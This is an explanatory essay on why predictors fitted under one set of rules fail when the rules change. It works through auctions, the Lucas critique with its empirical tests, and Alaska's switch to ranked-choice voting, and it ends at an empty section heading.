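# What happens to learned predictors when institutional rules change

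## What does a predictor learn when it is trained under one set of rules?

A predictor is a function that takes the known facts of a case and returns a guess about an unknown one, such as next year's tax receipts, the winner of a council seat, or the price a licence will fetch at auction. People usually fit a predictor to past cases in which both the facts and the outcome are on record, using a computer to search for the function that makes the smallest errors on them. Fitting doesn't require a theory of why the outcomes came about. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a machine learning textbook, credits the astronomer Edmund Halley with finding that "prediction requires no physics". In 1693 Halley turned the parish records of Breslau (now Wrocław) into a table of how many people were alive at each age, from which one could work out the odds that a person of a given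 age would die within the year.

The theory behind fitted predictors assumes that one fixed process generates all the data, and it defines success as doing well on new cases from that process. The assumption of a fixed process was fair for deaths in Breslau, a small town with little migration. It is much less safe when the process depends on rules that a legislature, a regulator or an auctioneer can replace.

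Halley's own application contains an example. In 1692 William III of England was selling life annuities, which pay the buyer a fixed sum every year until death, for fourteen times the annual payout. This flat price was too low for young buyers and too high for old ones. Halley's table gives the odds of dying at each age, which do not depend on the price of annuities. Suppose a predictor instead estimates how long the average annuity buyer will collect payments. A flat price should attract young buyers, so a predictor fitted to the king's sales would forecast many years of payments. If the king then charged each buyer according to age, older people would start to buy, and the forecast would be too long even though the odds of dying at each age had not risen.

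### Rules, wants and choices

Let $M$ be the *mechanism*, the rules that determine what people may do (cast one vote, submit a ranking, bid) and how their actions turn into outcomes. The definition goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who described a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed in advance, assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007, *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*). A *regime* is a period or place in which one mechanism is in force.

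Let $t$ be what the participants privately want. Each of them has a *decision rule*, or strategy, $s_M(t)$: a way of choosing an action given what she wants, what she believes about other people and what the rules reward. The subscript is there because the same person with the same wants may act differently under different rules. The outcome is then

$$y = M(s_M(t)).$$

A *reduced-form predictor* maps observed inputs $x$ directly to outcomes. If it fits perfectly, it returns the average of $M(s_M(t))$ among cases with inputs $x$. So it learns the composite of the rules and the responses to them, without separating the two.

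Suppose a tax office takes 20% of reported earnings and people report 90% of what they earn. Receipts are then 18% of earnings every year, and a model that learns the number 0.18 fits those years exactly. But 0.18 is the product of a rule (0.20) and a habit (0.90), and the habit may depend on the rule. If the government raises the rate to 30%, the model will still predict 18%, while actual receipts will rise to 27% of earnings if people keep reporting 90%, or to 24% if the higher rate leads them to report only 80%.

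Replacing $M$ with new rules $M'$ thus changes the formula twice, once in the outer function and once in the decision rule inside it. The economist Robert Lucas based his critique of policy forecasting on the inner change. The distinction between rules and behaviour is older. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, listed four kinds of equation in an economic model: equations of economic behaviour, institutional rules (such as tax schedules, price controls and bank reserve requirements), technological laws, and identities (statements true by definition, such as that savings equal investment). He also defined the reduced form, which is what remains after solving the system so that each outcome depends only on variables settled beforehand and random disturbances. In the reduced form, the rules and the behaviour no longer appear as separate equations.

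The alternative is a *structural model*, which represents preferences, beliefs and rules separately, so that an analyst can replace the old rules with new ones and recompute the behaviour. It depends on *policy invariance*, the assumption that some quantity, usually people's preferences, stays the same when the rules change. Either kind of model can supply a *counterfactual prediction*, a prediction of what would happen under rules or conditions other than those observed. The reduced-form predictor carries over everything from the old regime, while the structural model carries over only the parts that its author believes to be invariant.

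### Four things that can change

The *mechanical effect* is the change in outcomes that would result if the new rules applied to unchanged actions, $M'(s_M(t)) - M(s_M(t))$. In the tax example, it is the change from 18% to 27%. The *behavioural effect* is the further change that comes from people acting differently, $M'(s_{M'}(t)) - M'(s_M(t))$. In the same example, it is the change from 27% back to 24%. Both effects are defined for a fixed set of participants. The *entry effect* is the further change that comes from different people, candidates or firms taking part, such as the older annuity buyers.

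A change of rules can also change what data are recorded. For example, ballots that let voters mark only one candidate contain no second choices. This matters because calculating the mechanical effect of a change requires applying the new rules to old actions. Old bids can be run through a new auction format, but old single-choice ballots can't be used in a ranked count until someone fills in the missing preferences, so the result depends partly on a guess about voters.

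A similar problem arises in medicine. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) gives the example of cancer screening that starts at 45 instead of 50. A model fitted to the earlier years will tend to miss the cancers that doctors now find in people between those ages, because nobody was screening them before. Their health may not have changed, but more of them now get tested, so more have a diagnosis on file.

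### One auction, worked through

A simple auction lets us calculate the mechanical and behavioural effects exactly. A seller offers one item to two bidders. Each bidder knows her own value $t$, which is what the item is worth to her, but knows only that her rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Both are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average profit. The economist Jonathan Levin works through this case for several auction formats in *Notes on the Revenue Equivalence Theorem*.

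In a second-price auction with two bidders, the higher bidder wins and pays the loser's bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. Bidding below her value can only make her lose auctions she would have won at a price below her value, and bidding above it can only make her win auctions at a price above her value. So she bids her value, $s_M(t) = t$. If the two values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the higher averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3. The seller collects the lower value, so expected revenue is 1/3.

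The seller has kept a record of every bid and considers switching to a first-price auction, in which the winner pays her own bid. An analyst applies the new rule to the old bids, finds that the higher bid averages 2/3, and forecasts that revenue will double.

It will not, because a bidder who bids her full value in a first-price auction makes no profit even when she wins. She has to bid less, and the lecture slides of UBC's *Auction Theory II*, from the University of British Columbia, show how much less. Suppose her rival bids half of her own value. Then a bid of $b$ wins whenever the rival's value is below $2b$, which has probability $2b$. The expected profit is the chance of winning times the gain from winning:

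$$2b(t - b) = 2tb - 2b^2.$$

The slope of this expression is $2t - 4b$, which is zero at $b = t/2$. So if one bidder bids half her value, the other's best reply is to bid half of her own. Neither then has a reason to change her strategy, which makes this an equilibrium. The higher value averages 2/3 and the winning bid is now half of it, so expected revenue is 1/3, as before.

The mechanical effect of the switch is +1/3 and the behavioural effect is −1/3. The analyst got the first one right and left out the second. Levin's notes also cover an auction in which the winner pays the average of the two bids and an all-pay auction, in which the loser pays too. The same two calculations give:

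| New rules | Revenue if everyone still bid her full value | Equilibrium bid at value $t$ | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price (no change) | 1/3 | $t$ | 1/3 |
| Winner pays the average of the two bids | 1/2 | $2t/3$ | 1/3 |
| First-price | 2/3 | $t/2$ | 1/3 |
| All-pay | 1 | $t^2/2$ | 1/3 |

The last column is constant because of the revenue equivalence theorem, which Levin's notes cover. The theorem applies to any auction format in which the highest bid wins, bids rise with value and a bidder with a value of zero pays nothing. It also assumes that bidders are risk-neutral, draw their values from the same distribution and play the equilibrium.

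The two formats would no longer raise equal revenue if the first-price format attracted a third bidder of the same kind. The equilibrium bid would rise to two thirds of value, the highest of the three values would average 3/4, and revenue would rise by 1/6 to 1/2. Of that gain, only 1/24 comes from having a third value to choose from. The other 1/8 comes from all three bidding a larger share of their values.

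An analyst who ignored the bids and projected the old average revenue forward would have correctly forecast 1/3, because the revenue equivalence theorem applies here. But the analyst could not tell from the old average whether the theorem's conditions hold. Projecting old averages also fails for other questions. In the second-price records, the price exceeds 1/2 in one auction out of four, when both bidders' values do. In the first-price auction it never does, because nobody bids above 1/2. A predictor that estimates the price from the winning bid fails too, because the price averages half the winning bid under the old rules and equals it under the new ones.

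### Why more of the same data does not help

Suppose the analyst who forecast 2/3 asks for data from more second-price auctions to be sure. The standard error of the estimated average higher bid is about 0.024 with 100 auctions and about 0.00024 with a million. The forecast gets closer to 2/3, but the correct answer is still 1/3. The usual test on held-out second-price auctions would not catch this error, since it only checks whether the analyst predicts bids correctly under the old rules.

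Koopmans made the same distinction in general terms, between errors caused by having too few observations and limits on inference that would remain with infinitely many. The auction error is of the second kind. Avoiding it depends on *coverage*, the range of rules and situations in the training data, and a million second-price auctions cover only one mechanism. If the seller had used several formats, a predictor could take the format as an input and learn how outcomes vary with it, at least for the formats on record.

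The second-price data are still useful for building a structural model. Bidders in that format bid their values, so the records show how values are distributed. The model combines that distribution with the first-price rule and solves for the new bids as above, which gives 1/3. The accuracy of this prediction depends on whether the same kinds of bidders turn up with the same values and whether they reach the equilibrium, and the records cannot confirm either condition.

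### Rule changes and other kinds of shift

Predictors also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with rules. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) defines dataset shift as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs between training and use. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines the main types. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the link from inputs to outcome stays the same, as when a town ages but a pensioner on a given income still pays the same tax. In prior probability shift, the outcome becomes more or less common but cases with a given outcome look the same, as when more patients have flu but its symptoms don't change. In concept shift, the link from inputs to outcome changes but the distribution of inputs stays the same.

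Statistically, a rule change looks most like concept shift, since the same taxpayer now gets a different bill. But it isn't purely concept shift, because it can also change the mix of inputs by changing who enters. A standard remedy for such a change in inputs, known as covariate shift, is to give more weight to old cases that resemble the new population. This works only if the old data include enough of those cases, and a rule change can leave them with none. For example, data from second-price auctions include no auctions held under a rule that the winner pays her own bid, so reweighting can't make up for their absence.

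Some shifts happen without anyone deciding on them. Ji and colleagues describe a sepsis alert at the University of Michigan Hospital that began to give spurious warnings in April 2020, when the pandemic changed who the patients were. The hospital had to switch it off. To measure how often models go out of date, the researchers fitted one model to the previous year's data and another to the current year's, ran both on the current year's patients, and counted the older model as out of date if the newer one did clearly better. Across 242 health outcomes from 2015 to 2020, 9.7% of the 1,010 comparisons showed a shift in the whole population, and 93.0% showed one in some subgroup. The comparison doesn't identify the cause of a shift, and it needs outcomes from after the change, which a government still deciding on a reform does not have.

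Such a government does have the text of the new rules, and Koopmans saw the value of knowing them. He wrote that knowledge of the past distribution is enough for prediction as long as the structure behind it does not change between the observation and forecast periods. He gave two examples of such a change, a shift in consumers' preferences and a change in the level or progression of income tax. He thought the forecaster is likely to know how the tax change affects the model, since policy brings it about.

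That knowledge covers $M'$, which is written in the bill, but not $s_{M'}$. The obvious place to look for $s_{M'}$ is somewhere the rules are already in force. The book on dataset shift opens with an example of this by the computer scientist Amos Storkey. The imaginary country of Albodora has cut underage drinking with a certain measure, and politicians in neighbouring Bodalecia want to copy it. Albodora's figures record how Albodorans respond to the measure, but Bodalecians may respond differently, so Bodalecia's forecaster has to decide how much of the result came from the measure and how much from the Albodorans themselves.

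## Why can a relationship that held for years break when policy changes?

Bodalecia's forecaster has to worry that people in another country are different, but a forecast can also go wrong within one country, where the people stay the same, because what they do depends on what they expect the government to do. *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, which Lucas presented at a conference in 1973 and published in 1976, made this argument against the large economic models of his day. The models were systems of equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices. Economists used them to forecast the next few quarters and to compare policies, and their simulations implied that a country that accepted higher inflation could have permanently lower unemployment.

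The models had the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t).$$

$t$ stands for time, $y_t$ for the state of the economy, $x_t$ for outside influences such as tax rates, and $\varepsilon_t$ for random shocks. The vector $\theta$ holds numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, they chose a future path for $x$, ran the equation forward with the estimated $\theta$, and compared the result with that of another path.

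Lucas objected that $\theta$ comes from people's decision rules, and that these depend on how people expect $x$ to behave. A household that gets a tax cut will spend more of it if it expects the cut to last. So a policy that changes the behaviour of $x$ will usually change $\theta$ as well. He proposed writing policy as a rule with its own parameters $\lambda$:

$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t).$$

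For example, $\lambda$ might describe how much taxes fall in a recession, while $\eta_t$ is random variation in policy. Changing the policy then means changing $\lambda$, which alters both the path of $x$ and the value of $\theta$.

Households in the old simulations spent more when their incomes rose, but their decision rules stayed fixed. The simulations therefore left out the part of the behavioural effect that comes from people adopting new rules. As with the second-price auctions, more data from the old regime wouldn't have helped, because the true $\theta$ is different under the new policy.

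Lucas's simplest example is a household that spends a fixed share of its *permanent income*, the steady income it expects over the long run. For a certain pattern of income, the household's best estimate of its permanent income is a weighted average of its past incomes, with smaller weights on earlier years. An economist who fits spending to past incomes will recover the weights and forecast well. Now suppose the government announces a permanent supplement. The household immediately raises its spending by the full amount, but the fitted equation treats the supplement like any other rise in income, which might not last, and so predicts a gradual increase in spending. If the weights shrink by 40% with each year back and the household discounts next year's income by 5%, Lucas's formula gives a first-year forecast of only 43% of the true effect. An economist who knew the theory, and knew that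 the household had heard the announcement, could have predicted the full increase.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Lucas wrote that earlier economists had at least implied almost everything in his essay. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, a history by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), traces the idea to Ragnar Frisch's 1938 review of Jan Tinbergen's statistical model of business cycles. Frisch complained that Tinbergen's equations were not *autonomous*. An equation is autonomous to the degree that it still holds when other parts of the system change.

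Trygve Haavelmo illustrated this problem with a car in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Anyone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find an accurate relationship between throttle position and top speed. The relationship is good enough for driving on that road, but it can break down if part of the car changes, and it doesn't explain how the car works.

Jacob Marschak applied the idea to government in 1953. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, he held that a government predicting the effects of its decisions must allow for changes in the structure of the economy, including those the decisions cause. He also held that how much a forecaster needs to know depends on the policy being considered. But Marschak thought that few policies would change the structure, and Tinbergen agreed that such changes were rare. Lucas went further, claiming that any change in policy would systematically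 alter the structure of the models. Since then, economists have mostly argued about whether these alterations are large enough to matter.

### Why a good forecasting record is not evidence

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well a few quarters ahead, but he argued that this success was "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation". As evidence, he noted that forecasters did not treat the models' parameters, $\theta$, as fixed. If $\theta$ were fixed, more data would always help, but forecasters ignored the figures from before 1947. They also re-estimated their equations often, and when an equation had predicted too high for several quarters, they lowered its intercept by the average of the recent errors.

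These habits make sense if $\theta$ drifts. Lucas borrowed a model from Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which each period's $\theta$ equals the last period's plus a random step. Suppose one coefficient takes steps with a standard deviation of 0.02 a quarter. Next quarter it will probably be within about 0.02 of its current value, so a forecaster who keeps updating it will do well. After 25 years the standard deviation of its total movement is 0.2, ten times as large, and it keeps growing without limit. A forecaster can therefore make small errors on next quarter's forecast and still have almost no idea of a policy's long-run effects. Lucas suspected that part of the drift was people adapting to changes in policy.

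The same goes for any predictor retrained every month. Its good record is not evidence of how well it will predict under a policy that was not in force during any of those months.

Even a recently updated model can fail in the first quarter after a policy change, because people's expectations can change immediately. Lucas's example was an income tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary. Households expect their after-tax incomes to recover, so they hardly cut their spending, and spending as a share of after-tax income jumps in that first quarter.

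### A tax credit that comes and goes

Lucas's second example, the investment tax credit, shows how large the error can be. The credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effects of such credits in 1967, in work that Lucas called the state of the art. They assumed that firms expect any change in the credit to be permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy now rather than later.

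A firm cares about the cost of using a machine for a year. Lucas took a cost of capital of 0.14 and a depreciation rate of 0.15 from Hall and Jorgenson. Suppose a firm spends \$100 on equipment when there is no tax credit. After a year it has given up \$114, counting the return it could have earned elsewhere, and its equipment is worth \$85, so the year's use has cost it \$29.

Now let the credit be \$10 for every \$100 spent. It lowers the price the firm pays today, but if it is still available next year it also lowers the value of the firm's used equipment, because buyers can then get new equipment more cheaply. So the cost of a year's use is

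$$1.14 \times (100 - \text{credit now}) - 0.85 \times (100 - \text{expected credit next year}).$$

(This leaves out the tax on profits, which scales all the effects equally.)

| What the firm faces | Credit now | Expected credit next year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, ever | \$0 | \$0 | \$29.00 |
| Permanent credit | \$10 | \$10 | \$26.10 |
| Credit now, certain to end | \$10 | \$0 | \$17.60 |
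| No credit now, certain to return | \$0 | \$10 | \$37.50 |
| No credit now, one chance in five of returning | \$0 | \$2 | \$30.70 |

In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment firms want rises in proportion to any fall in this cost, so we can compare the effects of policies by subtracting one cost from another. The Hall and Jorgenson method uses the difference between the first two rows, a saving of \$2.90.

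If the credit is instead available every other year, and everyone knows the pattern, the cost is \$17.60 in a year with the credit and \$37.50 in a year without it. The \$19.90 difference is about 7 times the standard estimate. Lucas also worked out a more realistic case, in which the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one. The cost in the off years is \$30.70, and the difference is \$13.10, about 4.5 times the standard estimate.

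Some of this difference arises because firms hold back on buying equipment in the off years. In those years, equipment costs more to use than the \$29 it would cost if no credit ever existed, because its value will drop when the credit returns. Compared with never having a credit, an on-and-off credit therefore lowers the cost by \$11.40 in the on years and raises it by \$1.70 in the off years.

The exact multiples depend on Lucas's assumption that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected them to be somewhat smaller with realistic delays. He also doubted that anyone could work out the effect of the credit the United States introduced in 1962, because it was new and firms had no past pattern from which to judge how long it would last. He was more hopeful about stable, well-understood measures built into the tax code, because the forecaster and the firms would then expect the same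 thing. He concluded that a government that wants to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

### Inflation and output

The third example concerns the *Phillips curve*, the tendency for output to be high and unemployment low when inflation is high. Lucas imagined many separate markets where sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. A seller should produce more if her price has risen because people want more of her product, but she has no reason to if all prices have risen together. She has to guess how much of the rise comes from each cause.

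Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the general price level around the level that everyone expected, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance of individual prices around the general level. If both follow normal distributions, her best guess is that a share

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

of any unexpected rise belongs to her own market. Suppose she raises output by $\beta$ percent for each 1% rise in the relative price of her product. Averaging over all the markets then gives

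$$\text{output above normal} = w\beta \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation}).$$

Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and the variances are equal, so that $w = 1/2$, and that inflation has varied at random around an average of 2%, which everyone expects. An economist who plots output against inflation will find a stable line, with output above normal by half of (inflation − 2), and might conclude from it that 6% inflation would keep output 2% above normal. But output is above normal only while inflation is higher than people expect. Once the government has held inflation at 6% long enough for people to expect it, output is above normal by half of (inflation − 6), which is zero at 6% inflation.

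The slope of the line can change too. If the new policy is also erratic, so that $\sigma^2$ triples, $w$ falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Sellers learn that most price movements are general, so they respond half as much to each one. The slope that the economist measured depended partly on how variable prices used to be.

Economists' standard test for a permanent trade-off was to add the previous year's inflation to the equation and sum the two coefficients. They took a sum of zero to mean that there was no lasting trade-off. Lucas showed that this test can fail. If half of any deviation of inflation from its average carries over to the next year, the coefficients are 0.5 and −0.25, and their sum of 0.25 implies a lasting trade-off even though none exists.

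Goutsmedt and colleagues note that US inflation peaked at 12% in December 1974 and that unemployment reached 9% soon afterwards, a combination the old Phillips curve did not allow. They think Lucas's paper owed much of its success to readers who took it as an explanation of these events. Several builders of the older models, including Lawrence Klein and Otto Eckstein, thought the events had other causes.

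### How often does the effect show up in data?

Lucas's paper did not statistically test whether the models' coefficients had changed. *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Sergi's history of the debate, quotes the economist Alan Blinder complaining in 1984 that the phrase "Lucas critique" ended conversations, although he had seen no persuasive evidence that the effect was important. Lucas and Thomas Sargent had agreed in 1979 that whether a given model survives a change of policy is an empirical question.

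An early test used the appointment of Paul Volcker as chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in August 1979, after which monetary policy became much tighter. Olivier Blanchard took two equations from models in official use, estimated them on data from before the change, then checked whether the coefficients moved when he added later years. By Sergi's account, the equation linking long-term interest rates to short-term ones broke, while the Phillips curve held. Investors set long-term rates largely by guessing what the central bank will do over the coming years, so one would expect a change of policy to affect that equation first.

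Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper, classified the evidence in each, and found "virtually no evidence" that supported the critique empirically. They also used British data on the demand for money to show how a test for *super exogeneity* can provide evidence against the critique. The researcher finds a period in which the behaviour of the explanatory variables clearly changed, and checks whether the equation that uses them stayed the same. If it did, people's responses apparently did not depend on how those variables used to behave.

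A test that finds no change is informative only if it would have detected one. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) simulated an economy in which the critique matters by construction. The super exogeneity test could not detect it in samples of realistic size.

In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2002), Rudebusch objected that Lindé's economy was unrealistic and that the equations Lindé tested were no longer of much interest. Rudebusch ran a similar experiment with a model fitted to US data. People in his artificial economies look ahead, to varying degrees, when they set prices and decide how much to spend. The central bank follows one interest rate rule for 120 quarters and another for the next 120. He took the rules from published estimates of how the Federal Reserve behaved in earlier and later decades. By one estimate, the Fed raised interest rates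 by 0.81 points for each point of inflation between 1960 and 1979, and by 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997.

Rudebusch then fitted a simple model without expectations to each artificial history and used the standard Chow test to check whether its coefficients differed between the two halves. He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules. When nothing has changed, the test falsely detects a change 5% of the time. Across the economies with forward-looking people, it detected a change in a median of 6% of samples, and in 15.8% at most. Detection was this rare even though people learned the new rule immediately and the test used the correct date of the change, both of which made detection easier.

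Rudebusch concluded that these policy shifts had a small effect that was also hard to detect, because the fitted coefficients moved little. The result depends on how strongly interest rates affect output. When he roughly doubled that sensitivity, the highest detection rate rose to 45.4%. He also cautioned that a model that holds up through past policy shifts might not be suitable for analyzing rules outside the historical record.

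Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, disputed both the test and the choice of rules. The Chow test assumes that an equation's random errors are equally variable before and after the change. In their simulated economy, the switch to a stricter central bank made output and inflation much less volatile and cut the variance of the errors by more than half. The uncorrected test detected the change in the output and inflation equations no more than 10% of the time. Correcting for the difference in variance raised the detection rate about fivefold, and the same correction overturned the earlier finding of stability in actual US data.

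Lubik and Surico's result depends on the view that the central bank responded weakly to inflation in the 1970s. If a central bank raises interest rates by less than inflation rises, borrowing gets cheaper in real terms, which encourages spending and pushes prices up. Inflation can then rise just because people expect it to. Rudebusch's method could not handle such a rule, so he raised the estimated response from 0.81 to 1.1. Lubik and Surico kept a weak response for the early period, and the switch away from it changes the economy greatly. When they simulated a change between two rules that both respond strongly to inflation, the correction made much less difference. So the two sides agree that the Lucas effect is modest when both rules keep inflation under control, and disagree mainly about how far policy moved around 1980.

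### Shifts in averages

Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, argued that most systematic forecast failures have a different cause, a shift in the long-run average of a series. He reached this conclusion by working out algebraically what each kind of mistake or change does to a forecast.

Suppose unemployment averages 5% and half of any deviation from the average carries over to the next year. If unemployment is 6% this year, the forecast for next year is 5.5%, and if it is 4%, the forecast is 4.5%. If people's behaviour changes so that 80% of a deviation carries over, the correct forecasts become 5.8% and 4.2%. The old model's forecast is too low in the first case and too high in the second, so its errors cancel over time. Suppose instead that the carry-over stays at half but the average rises to 7%. The correct forecasts are then 6.5% and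 5.5%, and the old model's forecast is one point too low in both cases, so its errors add up and someone will soon notice them.

Hendry's simulations confirmed that changes of the first kind are hard to detect. He generated 120 observations from a system of two variables and, halfway through, reversed the sign of three of the four coefficients that linked each period to the next. A standard test detected the change less than a quarter of the time. He concluded that the well-known breakdowns of economic models were not evidence for Lucas's argument. He also argued that sensible people, knowing how often forecasts fail, may adopt simple forecasting rules that cope well with sudden shifts, and that such rules need not change when policy does.

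But the coefficients that are hard to test are also the ones a government needs to predict what a policy will do. In Hendry's simulation, a model fitted across both halves gave misleading estimates of a shock's effects, although its forecasts showed little sign of the problem. So although Ericsson and Irons's literature search found few detected changes, we can't conclude that few occurred.

Lucas's explanation can also account for some shifts in averages. In the Phillips curve example, the old line overpredicts output by two points every year once people expect 6% inflation. Hendry found this kind of shift the most damaging, and here a change in expectations caused it. Rudebusch deliberately excluded such shifts from his experiment. He noted that a lower inflation target would change the constant terms of the fitted equations, called this an "obvious Lucas critique effect", and tested only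 the other coefficients.

### Changes too small to notice

Christopher Sims objected to Lucas in 1982 that governments rarely change their rules. Most policy consists of decisions within an existing rule, and people may see nothing new in them. Leeper and Zha (2003) turned this objection into a test that an analyst can apply before trusting a model. They distinguished changes within a regime, which don't affect how the public forms expectations, from changes of regime, which affect it in the way Lucas described. Their statistic compares the direct effects of a proposed policy change with their normal historical variation. If the effects are of ordinary size, they call the change *modest*, and the old model should still be a fair guide to its consequences.

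We can apply a simplified version of the calculation to the policy itself. Suppose a central bank's interest rate usually departs from its normal pattern by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.25 points a quarter. A single surprise cut of 0.25 points is then unremarkable. But suppose the bank makes that cut eight quarters in a row, for a total of 2 points. The sum of eight independent random departures would have a standard deviation of only about 0.71 points, so a total this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about once in 200 times. People would reasonably conclude that the bank had adopted a new policy, and the old coefficients would no longer be safe to use.

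Harrison (2014) of the Bank of England applied the same standard to *forward guidance*, in which a central bank announces its plans for future interest rates. He argued that simulations of such announcements are reliable only if the announcements are unlikely to make people revise their beliefs about how the bank will conduct policy. This limits the usefulness of the simulations, because central banks often make announcements to change what people expect.

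The test also needs a history of variation. Interest rates change often enough to show what is normal. A country that has counted votes the same way for a century has no such record for its voting method, and voters would almost certainly notice a different kind of ballot paper.

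## What happens to election forecasts when plurality gives way to ranked ballots?

Alaska began using ranked ballots in 2022. Before then, each voter in the state's general elections marked one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes won, a method known as *plurality voting*. Alaskans approved the new system in 2020 and have since rejected two attempts to repeal it, in 2024 and November 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*).

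General elections there now use *instant-runoff voting*, the usual form of ranked choice voting for a single seat. Voters rank the candidates in order of preference but don't have to rank them all. Officials count the first choices, and a candidate with more than half of them wins. Otherwise, officials eliminate the last-place candidate and move each of that candidate's ballots to the next person ranked on it who is still in the race. They repeat this until someone has a majority of the ballots still in the count. A ballot that ranks none of the remaining candidates is *exhausted* and drops out of the count.

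### The count of August 2022

The first election under the new rules was a special election for Alaska's only seat in the US House of Representatives. Republican Don Young had held the seat since 1973 and died in March 2022. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, the former governor Sarah Palin and the businessman Nick Begich. RCVis' *Alaska Special Congressional Election (unofficial 8-31-2022)* (2022) gives the totals for each round:

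| | First choices | Transfers from Begich | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,761 | +15,445 | 91,206 |
| Palin | 58,945 | +27,042 | 85,987 |
| Begich | 53,756 | out | |
| Neither finalist | | 11,269 | |

Peltola beat Palin by 5,219 votes in Alaska's 2022 special House election. A forecaster who had only ever seen plurality elections could have predicted the first choices exactly and still picked the wrong winner, because they would have had to guess the transfers. The obvious guess is that people who vote for one Republican prefer the other Republican to a Democrat. Under that assumption, all of Begich's votes pass to Palin, giving her 112,701 votes and a win by 36,940.

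Palin started 16,816 votes behind Peltola, a deficit equal to 31.3% of Begich's total. To win, her share of his ballots had to exceed Peltola's by more than 31.3 percentage points. She got 50.3% and Peltola got 28.7%, a gap of 21.6 points. The other 21% of Begich's voters ranked neither of them.

People who knew the state well also had to guess. While officials were still counting, the Alaskan pollster Ivan Moore thought Peltola would probably need to lead by at least 10 points on first choices to survive the transfers, according to the Juneau Empire's *Odds and unends from a primarily special campaign*. Given the actual transfers, she needed a lead of 6.2 points and had 8.9.

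*Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026) reports where the ballots of several losing candidates went. Huang wrote for FairVote, which campaigns for ranked voting, but the figures come from the state's count and published ballot records. In the table, the natural guess is the finalist a forecaster would expect these voters to prefer, judging by party or name.

| Losing candidate | Natural guess | Went to that finalist | Went to the other finalist | Went to neither |
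|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich, House 2022 | Palin | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Hafner, House 2026 | Hill | 45% | 6% | 49% |
| Heikes, Senate 2026 | Senator Sullivan | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| Daniel J. Sullivan, Senate 2026 | Senator Sullivan | 23% | 34% | 43% |

The guess gets the direction right in the first three rows, but even in the best case barely half the ballots went where it predicted. In the 2026 House race it would again have produced the wrong winner. Begich, by then the incumbent, had 47.5% of first choices, and Bill Hill, an independent whom the state's Democrats supported, had 41.7%. Eric Hafner, a Democrat serving a federal prison sentence whose own party had asked voters not to support him, had 7.3% on election night (Hanson, 2026, *Forget the second Dan Sullivan. Eric Hafner was Alaska's bigger spoiler*). If his final share was about the same, giving all of it to Hill would have put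 Hill ahead by 49.0% to 47.5%. Begich won the final round with 51.35%.

### What single-choice records leave out

Rosenman and Liang (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls*, counted the quantities a forecaster needs to know. With three candidates, a voter can fill in a ranked ballot in 15 ways: three rank one candidate, six rank two and six rank all three. If the race goes to a final round, the winner depends on five margins. Two compare the candidates' first-choice votes, and three are the head-to-head margins between each pair. The number of margins rises to 17 with four candidates and 49 with five.

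Plurality records contain only the margins between first choices, which are two of the five margins in a three-way race and three of the 17 in a four-way race. The head-to-head margins were decisive in Alaska's August 2022 special election. On voters' rankings, Begich would have beaten Palin one on one, and he would have beaten Peltola by more than 5 points. He lost because he was 5,189 first choices behind Palin and was eliminated before he could face either of them. A forecaster therefore needs to predict the order of elimination as well as where the eliminated candidates' votes go.

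The mechanical effect is hard to calculate because plurality ballots don't record full rankings. If each one is treated literally as a ranking with a single name, no votes transfer, and the plurality leader always wins the instant runoff. On that reading, the reform has no mechanical effect on the winner, and its whole effect comes from how voters fill in the extra lines and which candidates run.

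Ranked ballots also allow the calculation in the other direction, by counting only the first choices. Peltola wins the 2022 special election either way. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023) did this for 1,171 elections in which nobody had a majority of first choices. The leader on first choices also won the ranked count in 76.1% of them, and transfers changed the winner in the rest.

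One in four is probably too high for ordinary single-seat elections. The sample leaves out every race that someone won outright, and 1,066 of its 1,171 races were Scottish council elections, most of which filled several seats. The researchers recounted those races as if each had filled only one seat, and they noted that such contests tend to be very close. The figure is also based on the assumption that voters would have made the same first choices under plurality, although they knew they could rank other candidates too.

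### Voters who fill in the ballot differently

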